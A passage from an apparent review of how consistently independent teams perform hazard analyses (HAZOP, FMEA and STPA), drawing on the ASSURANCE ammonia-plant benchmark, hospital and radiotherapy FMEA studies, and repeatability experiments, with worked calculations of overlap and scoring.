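| 10-inch pipe of refrigerated ammonia ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Feed pipe has a major leak | 42 | 26 |

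For the truck unloading arm, one team expected a failure about once in 270 years and another about once in 6.7 million years.

Much of the disagreement about pipes concerned simple facts. The teams assumed lengths between 10 and 1,000 metres for the same feed pipe, and a longer pipe has more places to fail. For the 10-inch pipe, one team counted 20 hours of use a year while others counted the whole year, which changes the frequency by a factor of 438. When all the teams were told to assume 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours of use, the ratio for this pipe fell from 20,000 to 6. The plant's staff could have settled such questions, but the teams had visited only once, and later questions to staff went through the coordinators. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore treat part of the original spread as a shortcoming of the exercise, not of risk analysis in general.

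They describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. But their own figures show that the ratio for the ship's arm was still above 600, and that the ratio for the truck tank rose to more than 3,000 because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one.

The truck unloading arm is the most instructive case for hazard identification. The team with the highest estimate divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange (the rim where two pipes join) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team estimated the other three by judgement, and these dominated the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the spread would fall to one or two orders of magnitude without it.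 But trucks do sometimes move while connected, and a team that considers this may be closer to the truth than five teams that rely on data for broken arms. The benchmark measured only how far the teams agreed, not which of them was right.

### Agreement on the order of the accidents

Lauridsen and colleagues found that the six teams that used probabilities agreed well on the ranking, even though the numbers differed widely. Four of the six put the ship's unloading arm first, and in the project's ranking all six put the truck tank last. A company that uses the analysis only to decide what to fix first might therefore tolerate large differences in the numbers.

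The teams agree less about the middle of the list. All six gave first-round frequencies for the same eight accidents. The rank correlation between teams, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, averages about 0.62 over all pairs. Without the truck tank, it falls to about 0.42. One team ranked the truck unloading arm first of the eight and two others ranked it sixth, so a company with money for three improvements might or might not have spent some of it there, depending on the team.

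The seventh team ranked the accidents quite differently because it used a deterministic approach, which counts how many independent failures must happen together before an accident occurs. The rupture of a truck tank needs only one or two, so this team placed it among the most likely accidents, while the other six considered it the least likely. An accident at the ship's unloading arm needs four, so the team placed it among the least likely, although four of the other teams ranked it as the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers does not measure how strong each one is, and one very reliable barrier can protect better than four weak ones.

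### One name for several accidents

The teams also calculated how far a dangerous concentration of ammonia would spread, but some of them analysed different accidents under the same name. For "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, so that only vapour escaped through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. In calm night-time conditions (the project's "F2" weather), the calculated distance to a concentration lethal to 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

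An auditor matching hazard logs would probably have classed these entries as "same wording" and counted them as agreement. In their table of contributors to uncertainty, Lauridsen and colleagues gave scenario definition five stars, more than any other factor. They gave two stars to differences in the qualitative analysis, which includes hazard identification.

These differences affected decisions. The project compared the teams' results with a Dutch limit on how many people an accident of a given frequency may kill. Every team that calculated this risk found it above the limit, using an invented and deliberately dense population around the plant. But their estimates of the number of people affected at a frequency of once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000.

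A team's stated uncertainty would not have revealed how much the teams differed. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of estimates between teams. A company with one analysis and one error range could therefore easily underestimate how different a second analysis would be.

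### HAZOPs of the same process at different sites

Benchmarks are expensive, and the teams in them know their work will be compared. Companies that run the same process at several sites normally hold a separate HAZOP at each one, and these studies can also be compared. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) compared HAZOPs for two processes, each run at several sites. (A PHA, or process hazard analysis, is the wider class of studies that includes HAZOP.) They found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised by only one site as by all of them.

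How much overlap this implies depends on the number of sites and on the hazards that fall in between. Suppose that there are three sites, that *n* hazards appear at one site only, that another *n* appear at all three, and that *m* appear at exactly two. Pooled over the three possible pairs of sites, the overlap is

(3n + m) / (5n + 3m)

This figure is 60% if no hazard appears at exactly two sites, and it falls towards 33% as the number of such hazards grows. So the result is compatible with moderate agreement, but not with the 76% overlap between the two defence contractors at the end of their project.

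Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that "identical" facilities are rarely identical, and a site beside a river could have a flooding hazard that a site on a hill does not. Two sites' teams may also agree more than independent teams would, if one had read the other's HAZOP before starting. A company's own records could show whether this happened.

Schmidt and Herbig write that HAZOPs of the same process differ because teams may structure the method differently, or may judge likelihood or consequences differently. They also found that teams can and do make different recommendations even after allowing for all three factors.

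Disagreement about recommendations adds to disagreement about hazards. If two teams share 60% of their hazards and recommend the same action for 70% of those, they agree on both the hazard and the action for only 42% of the hazards that either found. Suokas recognised this early and used the number of remedial measures as one way to judge how much the differences between analyses mattered. According to CORDIS, ASSURANCE also planned to examine how risk assessment helps in specifying risk-reduction measures, but its final conclusions are about frequencies, consequences and land-use planning. So although recommendations determine what changes at the plant, there is much less evidence on them than on risk estimates.

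Companies can make use of these differences. Downes (2008), in *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants*, describes how the chemical company FMC compared hazards across its hydrogen peroxide plants worldwide, and reports substantial benefits from doing this in addition to studying each plant separately. If only one site has recorded a hazard, the other sites can check whether it applies to them. This costs far less than commissioning a second HAZOP at every site, though it cannot uncover a hazard that all the sites have missed.

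*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia with those shown on each plant's piping and instrument diagrams. These safeguards include alarms, automatic shutdown functions and pressure relief valves. Completeness varied significantly with the HAZOP leader's experience and the consistency of the method, and it tended to improve when teams later revisited a HAZOP.

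A list of existing safeguards, unlike a list of hazards, can be checked against the plant's diagrams, so the Indonesian comparison is closer to a test of validity than of reproducibility. Two worksheets that each record 80 of 100 safeguards could list the same 80 or share only 60. Because the diagrams show only safeguards that the plant already has, the comparison cannot show whether a team should have recommended another one.

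### How much of the disagreement comes from HAZOP itself

ASSURANCE cannot show whether independent HAZOP teams agree, because only some of its teams used HAZOP or a similar method. Later benchmarks may not fill this gap. In *Benchmark exercise on risk assessment methods*, Carcassi, Hansen and colleagues compared risk assessments of an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station, but they aimed to identify differences between whole approaches. Suokas's parallel HAZOPs are better evidence because they applied the same method to the same object. Two of the three studies still fell short of full agreement on hazards.

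HAZOP results vary partly because teams divide the plant into different sections, called nodes. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns that a team can miss scenarios if it looks only at individual nodes, and recommends adding "global" nodes for events that affect several parts of the process, such as flooding or a loss of electric power. The refrigerated tank in ASSURANCE relied on three compressors to keep the ammonia at −33°C. If a team examined each compressor as a separate node, it might conclude that the other two could take over after a failure. Adding a global node would make the team more likely to consider a power cut that stops all three.

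Teams can also interpret the same guideword differently. For the line that carries ammonia from a ship to the tank, "no flow" could mean that somebody has closed a valve, which delays the delivery, or that the unloading arm has come off and ammonia is pouring onto the jetty. Both readings are correct, since no ammonia reaches the tank in either case, but a team that considers only the closed valve will not record the spill under this guideword. It may still find the spill under another, which is one reason two HAZOPs can differ line by line but identify similar hazards.

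The judgement of which causes are credible is harder to trace afterwards. If a HAZOP worksheet does not mention accidental movement of the truck, a reader cannot tell whether the team rejected this cause or never thought of it, unless the team recorded the causes it rejected.

The choice of method also affects the results. A master logic diagram starts from a release of ammonia, so it includes the large releases from the beginning. A HAZOP reaches them through deviations in individual parts of the plant, and produces more detail about valves and instruments along the way. The two lists would therefore differ greatly, entry by entry, even if both teams understood the plant equally well. The team that counted barriers also got a reversed ranking mainly because of its method.

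But teams that use the same general approach can still get different results. Two of the ASSURANCE teams relied only on generic failure data. They divided the plant into sections, listed the possible releases from each and looked up how often such equipment fails. They left out the plant's own safety measures, so they had fewer judgements to make than the other teams. Their first estimates for a rupture of the refrigerated tank's 20-inch pipe were only about 10% apart, but those for the truck unloading arm differed by a factor of 68. When the teams shared some assumptions, the factor for the arm fell to 12, but the factor for the truck tank was more than 300.

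## FMEA: differing failure lists, risk scores and priorities

The most detailed test of whether FMEA teams agree comes from hospitals, where staff apply FMEA to the steps in a patient's care. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl's 2010 doctoral thesis, describes how two groups in one London hospital trust analysed the same process in parallel. The groups largely agreed on how the process worked but not on how it could fail, even though FMEA in principle leaves less to the analysts' judgement than HAZOP does, which should make teams agree more closely. Shebl had already published the comparison in 2009 with Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber.

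### Two groups and two antibiotics

The process was the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that nurses give intravenously. Too high a dose can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff measure the drug's level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

Each group had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse. They all worked under the same hospital guidelines, and none had taken part in an FMEA before. The same two facilitators ran four 90-minute meetings for each group, with the same ground rules, ten-point scales, and first and last steps of the process. Each group settled its scores by consensus. The facilitators asked members to list failures from their own daily practice, so each group still brought its own experience.

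Group one's flowchart had eight main steps and group two's had ten, but both covered the same five stages: deciding to start the drug, prescribing it, administering it, monitoring it, and stopping or continuing it. Each group then listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

Shebl reports this as 17%, dividing 17 by the 100 entries on the two lists. That method understates the agreement, because two identical lists would score only 50%. The lists contain 83 distinct failures, so the overlap is 17/83, or about 20%. Each group shared 34% of its own list with the other. The agreement is still poor. Even halfway through their project, the two defence contractors had about twice this overlap, although they were analysing different designs.

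The capture-recapture estimate is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, including about 64 that neither group would have found. This estimate is fragile, partly because some of the 17 matches are loose. Shebl matched group one's "not finding the doctor to write prescription" with three of group two's entries, all about junior or locum doctors failing to write one. Shebl also matched a failure to check existing laboratory cultures with a failure to send a sample for culture. Rejecting both matches would raise the estimate to 167 failures, while adding three to the original 17 would lower it to 125.

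The groups also differed in membership, with a laboratory manager in group one and four pharmacists in group two, so a failure obvious to one group may have been hard for the other to think of. That would push the estimate up, whereas easily found failures usually bias it downward. It is also unclear what counts as one failure in a total of 147, since a failure to write a prescription can be one entry or three. The estimate gives reason to think that neither list was close to complete, but not much more.

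Shebl found more direct evidence of gaps by showing group one's list to a consultant. The consultant said it omitted the most common failing in practice, which is that staff do not record when they gave the dose and when they took the blood, so nobody can interpret the drug level. Group two had a version of this failure among its top five, so adding a second group would have filled this gap.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' lists of failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years involving the two drugs. Nine were of types that neither team had identified, and seven of these were omitted doses. Staff report only a small share of incidents, so the comparison cannot show what proportion of all failures the teams found. But it does show that two teams with very different lists can miss the same types of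 failure.

### The same failure with different scores

None of the 17 common failures received the same risk priority number from both groups. The table shows six of them, with the scores from Shebl's thesis.

| Failure | Group one's RPN | Group two's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Nurse not told of a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Patient has no line into a vein | 16 | 240 |
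| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not see the blood results | 168 | 280 |

Group one's RPNs for all its failures ranged from 12 to 168, and group two's from 32 to 576. For the failures both groups listed, the RPNs added up to 1,165 in group one and 4,518 in group two. The groups' severity, detectability and RPN scores differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.028, 0.010 and 0.001). The difference in probability scores fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), but with only 17 failures to compare, this is weak evidence that the groups agreed about probability.

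The detectability ratings accounted for a good deal of the gap. Over all 50 failures, group two's total RPN was 3.2 times group one's. When Shebl left out detectability and multiplied only the other two ratings, the ratio fell to 1.7.

The two groups ranked the 17 common failures in only loosely similar orders, so their scores didn't differ just because group two was harsher. The rank correlation, calculated from Shebl's figures, is about 0.40, or 0.56 without the doubtful match about finding a doctor. This is similar to the agreement among the ASSURANCE teams on the middle of their accident list.

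No failure appeared in both groups' top five. Group one was most concerned about unclear prescription changes, unmonitored treatment changes, and doctors not seeing the blood results. Group two was most concerned about doses given late, given incorrectly (at the wrong rate, for example), or delayed while staff wait for blood results. Group one also listed wrong times and wrong rates, but scored them at only 100.

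Shebl had hoped to test repeatability by asking both groups to score the failures again later, but the members could not spare the time. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be variation that either group would have shown if it had scored the same failures twice.

### How multiplication and cut-offs turn small differences into different actions

Suppose one team rates a failure 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detectability, while another rates it 8, 6 and 7. The ratings differ by only one point on each scale, but the RPNs are 7 × 5 × 6 = 210 and 8 × 6 × 7 = 336, so the second is 60% higher. If the company acts only on failures with an RPN above 250, it will add a safeguard only if it employs the second team.

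A one-point difference in each rating changes the RPN proportionally more when the ratings are low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 give an RPN of 8, while 3, 3 and 3 give 27.

The effect of a one-point disagreement also depends on which scale it is on. Shebl and colleagues take an example from an earlier engineering critique by Bowles. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216. With a cut-off of 250, that one-point difference would change the decision only for the first failure.

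Bowles's deeper objection is that the ratings are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such ratings has no clear meaning. The possible products are also unevenly spaced. Only 120 different values can occur from 1 to 1,000, and none lies between 900 and 1,000.

In the London results, a cut-off of 168 would have left group one with three failures to address and group two with 34. With a cut-off of 200, group one would have had none. A relative rule would have made the workloads similar, because if each group had addressed the failures above its own average RPN, group one would have had 26 and group two 24. But the groups would still have spent their time on largely different failures.

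Hospitals have no standard rule for choosing which failures to address. In the published FMEAs that Shebl reviewed, some teams addressed the top five or six failures, one addressed the top 30, and others used the average or a fixed number. The choice often depends on how much work a team can manage. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* (Bright, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of a treatment in which patients hold their breath to move the heart away from the beam. The team first considered a cut-off of 92, one standard deviation above their mean score, but this selected 33 items. A hospital safety adviser suggested about ten, and the team eventually made action plans for seven.

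The two London groups' recommendations differed about as much as the failures they listed. Group one made 26 recommendations and group two made 39, with nine in common. Shebl gives this overlap as 14%, again dividing by the sum of the two lists, but it is 16% of the 56 distinct recommendations. The nine included training, electronic prescribing, bar codes and more staff, most of which would suit almost any hospital process.

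For its top five failures, group one proposed pharmacist checks on every prescription and a special section of the drug chart for these two antibiotics. Group two proposed infusion pumps and teaching whoever takes the blood to write down the time. Education was the only remedy both groups proposed for their top five. A trust with money for a few changes would therefore have redesigned either its prescribing or its drug administration, depending on which group it had asked.

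### What a consensus score hides

Each London group agreed its scores in discussion, so nobody knows how far apart its members were beforehand. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, recorded these differences for an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a UK cancer centre. One author drafted a list of 34 failures, and the seven team members scored them separately before meeting. Individual ratings of severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points on the ten-point scale for 17 of the failures, and by seven points or more for ten of those.

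The raters worked in the same department and scored the same written list, so differences in wording or scope between lists cannot explain the gaps between their scores. The discussion showed that they had often imagined different versions of the same failure. For example, someone preparing a treatment plan can enter the wrong tissue density for a small pocket of gas or for a whole lung. One rater may have pictured the common, minor error while another pictured the rare, serious one.

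The team resolved such cases by agreeing on one version or by splitting the entry, and its choice could greatly change the score. One entry was a doctor outlining the tumour incorrectly. The team scored a severe error, which a colleague would be more likely to notice, and got an RPN of 120. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored the entry for a subtler error and got 240. Both scores are reasonable, but a second team that chose the subtler error would appear to disagree with the first by a factor of two.

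Consensus also did not solve the problem with multiplying the ratings. The team gave treatment of the wrong patient the maximum severity of 10, but rated it 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. Its RPN was therefore 40, and it ranked 31st of the 36 failures on the final list. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to rank by severity first, then occurrence, then detectability. Only four failures were in the top ten under both this ranking and the RPN ranking, although the ratings came from the same team in the same meeting. Wrong-patient failures also scored low in the London and breast radiotherapy studies. Group one gave the wrong-patient failure its lowest score, and three wrong-patient failures in the analysis by Bright and colleagues scored between 59 and 77, below the cut-off of 92.

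When a team publishes only its agreed scores, readers cannot see how much its raters disagreed. Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, examined a system that uses cameras to follow the patient's skin and stops the beam if the patient moves. Two physicists scored 38 failures independently, then the team discussed the discrepancies until it reached agreement. Bry and colleagues did not formally record or analyse the differences as a measure of variation between raters. They selected the nine failures with an RPN of 100 or more for further work.

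For those nine, the published table includes the gap between the two physicists' RPNs, which ranged from 0 to 66. These gaps show that whether a failure met the cut-off could depend on who scored it. Importing the wrong patient surface has an average RPN of exactly 100 and a gap of 65. Ratings of 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 from one physicist and 3 × 9 × 5 = 135 from the other would produce both figures. If the averages in the table are those of the two physicists, one of them must have scored this failure below 100. The same is true of choosing the wrong template, which has an average of 127.5 and a gap of 66. So one physicist working alone would have dropped at least one of the nine.

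The table does not give such figures for the other 29 failures. A failure with an agreed RPN of 90 might have scored 60 from one physicist and 125 from the other, and readers could not tell. Disagreement matters most for these failures because they received no further work.

Averaging has a similar effect. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an FMEA of another form of radiotherapy, individual RPNs in one group of raters reached 320, but the highest average was 207. Consensus and averaging are both acceptable ways to reach a decision, and a discussion like the one about tissue density probably improves the scores. But the individual ratings are the only evidence of how much the result depends on who took part.

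### Other comparisons between teams

The London result comes from one pair of groups. Other researchers have since compared teams in different ways and found agreement ranging from hardly better than chance to fairly good.

*A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021) compared two American cancer centres that use the same type of machine to irradiate the whole body. Staff from both centres drew up a single list of 87 failures together, so they could disagree only about the scores. The centres' top 20 lists shared only six failures, or 18% of the 34 that appeared on either list. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 87 would share between four and five on average.

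Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in practice. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked first at one centre but well down the other's top 20. The second centre also checks its manual calculation and measures the dose on every patient, so its staff may have felt more confident of catching the error. Ahmed and colleagues told raters to ignore existing quality checks but suspect that some did not. Differences between professions also affected the scores and are covered in a later section.

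When the physicists at one centre repeated their scoring about two years later, 16 of their original top 20 failure modes were still in the top 20. The physicists at the two centres had only nine of their top 20 in common. This rare direct comparison of repeatability with reproducibility suggests that a team's priorities can be fairly stable over time and still differ greatly from another team's. A hospital that checks its FMEA by asking the same people again could easily put too much trust in the result.

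Bright and colleagues report better agreement. One group of staff scored its list, and a second group from the same clinic then scored the same list after only 30 minutes of training. Only 5% of the average RPNs differed significantly between the groups. But with six people in one group and five in the other, a difference has to be large or very consistent to be statistically significant. The second group's mean score was 95, compared with 68 for the first. Its median was 96, so more than half of its scores would have passed the first group's original cut-off of 92. Only 33 of the first group's 165 scores had passed that cut-off.

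Agreement on the failures themselves was highest at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), two independent teams of pharmacists analysed how the hospital dispenses medicines. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures, and the paper describes 69 of the 90 as common to both. These cannot be 69 distinct failures, because the second team listed only 42. If the figure counts entries on both lists, 77% of entries had a match and the overlap was roughly 60%, about three times that in London.

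Even this may slightly overstate the overlap. Anjalee and colleagues also give the number of failures for each step of the process. For handing over medicines with spoken instructions, the first team listed 14 and the second listed six; for selecting pre-packed medicines, the first listed five and the second listed 12. If each entry could match only one entry from the other team in the same step, there would be at most 33 pairs, or 66 entries. So some matches must have been one-to-many or between different steps.

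The Sri Lankan teams had an easier task in some respects. All their members were pharmacists, and dispensing is a narrower process than the whole course of an antibiotic treatment. They also had less need to agree on priorities, because each team chose to act on most of the failures it listed (36 of 48 and 30 of 42).

Oldenhof, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2011) examined FMEA's consistency outside patient care, for laboratory methods, in *Consistency of FMEA used in the validation of analytical procedures*.

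### Whether FMEA is useful without reproducible scores

Defenders of FMEA say that its main benefit is the discussion. Shebl concluded that it is not a reliable way to identify or score failures, but considers it useful for helping a team understand its own process. All the London participants said that it had let them examine the process thoroughly with colleagues from other professions. The 21 UK hospital staff interviewed for *Failure mode and effects analysis* considered it subjective but said that it helped professionals get together.

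This is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon the method, but it rests mostly on what participants said afterwards. Evidence that the resulting changes made patients safer would be stronger. The London trust did not test its groups' recommendations. At the two American centres, 11 of the 40 safeguards listed against the top failures were new and came from the FMEA, such as assigning one therapist solely to watch whether the patient moves. But Ahmed and colleagues did not measure whether these new safeguards reduced errors, or whether an ordinary meeting would have produced the same ideas.

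If the benefit is a shared understanding, as the reply holds, a team has little reason to use an RPN of 210 or 336 to decide which failures to address. Shebl and colleagues accept this. They suggest that scores might guide a team, but warn against pursuing a lower RPN instead of safer care. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend reviewing every failure for possible improvements, whatever its rank.

Low overlap can even be useful if an organisation combines the lists. The two London groups each found 50 failures, and their combined list had 83. The obstacle is finding time for a second analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics over six months but completed only eight assessments, and seven of the other 11 failed for lack of time. A unit that struggles to complete one FMEA is unlikely to run two, but its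 members can score failures separately before they meet, as the lung radiotherapy team did, and keep those scores. That team's analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, including a two-hour meeting to settle the differences.

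## STPA: how far analysts reach the same unsafe control actions

FMEA teams can start from the same list of parts or process steps. In STPA, each team first draws its own control structure, the diagram of who controls what, and then works through the commands in it. Two teams can therefore diverge before they identify any unsafe control actions (UCAs).

Researchers have published very little on independent human teams applying STPA to the same system, so it is hard to say how far analysts diverge in practice. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists a lack of reliability and validity evidence among the long-standing problems of the wider family of systems methods. The US nuclear regulator had several groups analyse the same equipment but published no figure for how much their results overlapped. Most of the available measurements come from people who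 repeated their own analysis and from studies of a related method for investigating accidents.

### From the diagram to the list of unsafe control actions

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) argues that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective, and that they strongly affect the outcome because the rest of STPA builds on them.

Suppose teams A and B both analyse the emergency braking function from the first section. Both include the driver in their diagrams, who can press the brake pedal or switch the function on and off. Team A's braking controller has one command, "apply the brakes", while team B's has two, "brake partly" and "brake fully". Team B also includes the carmaker, which can install new software remotely. For each command, a team has four cases to consider: the command is withheld, given, mistimed, or applied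 too long or too briefly.

| Command | Team A's slots | Team B's slots |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the brake pedal | 4 | 4 |
| Driver switches the function on or off | 4 | 4 |
| Controller applies the brakes | 4 | 8 |
| Carmaker installs new software | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 20 |

Even if the teams think identically about everything they both drew, their measured overlap depends on how an auditor treats the braking commands. If the auditor decides that team A's "apply the brakes" matches neither of team B's two braking commands, the teams share 8 of 24 distinct slots (33%). If the auditor merges team B's two commands into one, they share 12 of 16 (75%). If the auditor splits team A's command in two, they share 16 of 20 (80%).

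Because Team A left the carmaker out of its control structure, it has nowhere to record an update that starts while the car is moving or an urgent fix that never arrives. No rule for matching unsafe control actions between teams can recover these. Merging partial and full braking into one command has a smaller effect. Team A can still record that the controller brakes too weakly, but nothing prompts it to ask whether partial braking went on too long before full braking began.

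A slot can produce several UCAs or none. In *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, vanHoudt and Thomas (2025) analyse software that shuts down an aircraft engine stuck at high thrust. They list eight UCAs for its single shutdown command: one for withholding it, three for giving it, two for bad timing and two for duration. They left out others to save time. Two of the three UCAs for giving the command concern an engine that is not stuck, one during a rejected take-off and one during landing. Another analyst could reasonably have written these two as one.

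The number of commands also affects everything downstream. If each slot produces two UCAs, team A will have 24 and team B 40. If each UCA has three possible causes, the final step gives 72 causes for team A and 120 for team B. In general,

number of causes = 4 × commands × UCAs per slot × causes per UCA

so team B's list stays two-thirds longer at every stage, purely because it drew five commands instead of three.

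Some differences appear only in the last step. In the aviation example, the software might shut down an engine in flight because it wrongly registers the aircraft as being on the ground. A team that left the feedback about whether the aircraft is on the ground out of its diagram could write the same UCA as a team that included it, but miss that cause. The two teams would then recommend different design changes. The hazard list also affects which UCAs a team records, because each UCA has to lead to a listed hazard. A team that never listed "the car is left standing in traffic" has little reason to record that the controller holds the brakes on after the obstacle has gone.

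Incomplete documents leave more room for such differences. *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of a digital system that shuts down a reactor. The design documents were extensive but did not explain the operators' work well enough for the team to label human actions accurately. For one slot, about an operator bypassing a shutdown function, an analyst could write only that there was "presumably" a hold point for checks, and another analyst might have assumed otherwise.

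The design can also change during the analysis. In *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), the developers changed their preliminary architecture several times while drawing the control structure, because the drawing exposed flaws. This is a good reason to use STPA early, but it makes agreement between analysts harder to test, since two teams that each fixed the flaws they found would soon be analysing different systems.

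### The same analysts on two occasions

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme and Stanton, 2021) reports the main experiment on STPA's consistency. The experiment compared STPA with two other methods that treat people and technology as one system. Analysts using EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links) examine what happens when links between tasks, people or information break. Those using Net-HARMS (the Network Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) look for risks in individual tasks and risks that emerge when tasks affect one another. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions.

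The experiment therefore tested repeatability. It did not test whether different teams agree.

The researchers scored the results with signal detection theory, which sorts every possible answer into one of four classes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a follow-up from the same research group, explains how this works for repeated analyses. The first session counts as a prediction of the second:

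- a **hit** is an item the analyst gave both times;
- a **miss** is an item given only the second time;
- a **false alarm** is an item given only the first time;
- a **correct rejection** is an item the analyst could have given but left out both times.

The hit rate is hits / (hits + misses), and the false alarm rate is false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections). The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four classes. With H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and R for correct rejections, it is

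(H × R − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

A value of 1 means the two sessions match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The follow-up treats 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

Suppose an analyst chooses 20 of 100 possible risks in each of two sessions, and 12 are the same both times. This gives 12 hits, 8 misses, 8 false alarms and 72 correct rejections. The hit rate is 0.60, the false alarm rate is 0.10 and the correlation is 0.50. The overlap between the two lists is 12/28, or 43%. So an analyst with a "moderate" score may have replaced 8 of 20 risks between sessions.

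The correlation also depends on how many possible risks the researchers allow for. With 1,000 instead of 100, the same two lists would have a correlation of 0.59. Cohen's kappa has the same problem with hazard lists.

Hulme and Stanton found weak to moderate repeatability for all three methods. STPA produced the most risks, but the methods did not differ significantly. This result does not support the idea that STPA's more formal procedure makes an analyst's results more stable, though it does not prove the methods equal either. If people's own answers change this much when they repeat an analysis, some of the difference between any two STPA analyses probably does not come from training or viewpoint.

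Validity, measured against an external reference, was also weak to moderate. In this kind of research, the reference is usually an expert's analysis, and matching it is a narrower test than matching the system's real hazards. A real risk that the expert overlooked counts as a false alarm, which can lower the score of a method that identifies many risks.

The result also weakens comparisons that rely on one analyst per method. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme had four analysts each apply a different method to the same hypothetical work system. STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis, with the highest hit rate and Matthews correlation. But the analyst who used STPA may have been the best of the four, or may have performed better than usual.

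Pooling several analysts' work might help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses. The 2023 follow-up notes that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. For a hazard log, the extra hits often justify the false alarms, but less so if each STPA already has hundreds of UCAs to review.

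### Different analysts with the same control structure

The 2023 follow-up did compare different people, but it used methods for explaining past accidents. One of them, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), shares STPA's theory and uses the same kind of control structure. Thirty safety and human factors practitioners received training and then analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They repeated the training and analysis four weeks later.

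The researchers gave participants a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the accident. Participants assigned each factor to a mechanism and classified what had gone wrong there. The table shows the hit rates for CAST. The researchers regarded values above 0.8 as acceptable.

| Task | Same person, four weeks apart (mean, 30 people) | Different people (median, 10 people) |
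|---|---|---|
| Assigning factors | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Classifying failures | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Different people appear to have agreed with one another about as well as individuals agreed with themselves. However, the columns are not quite comparable, because the ten people in the second column were experienced practitioners and the researchers compared only their second analyses, done after the extra training. A fairer comparison would use the same ten people in both columns.

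The participants did not have to draw a control structure or find factors, the two steps where STPA teams have most freedom. Their hit rate of 0.57 therefore suggests that analysts doing a full STPA would agree less. But most participants had little experience with CAST and only an hour for the analysis. A trained team with several weeks might do better.

An older comparison, cited in the follow-up, gave a somewhat higher figure. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson examined four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea and found that the causal factors identified using CAST overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for another method, AcciMap. Analysts using STPA may agree less than this because they have to imagine what could go wrong, whereas accident analysts already know what did.

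### Student groups with similar scores

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had three groups of seven students use STPA to derive safety requirements for software. The groups' mean "recall" was 0.443, with a standard deviation of 0.038. Group scores of about 0.40, 0.46 and 0.47 would fit these figures. The recall results seem to show that STPA gives consistent results, but the groups' coverage of different types of requirement varied more, from 60% to 80%.

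But the three groups applied STPA to different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. So their requirements could not have matched, however consistent the method was.

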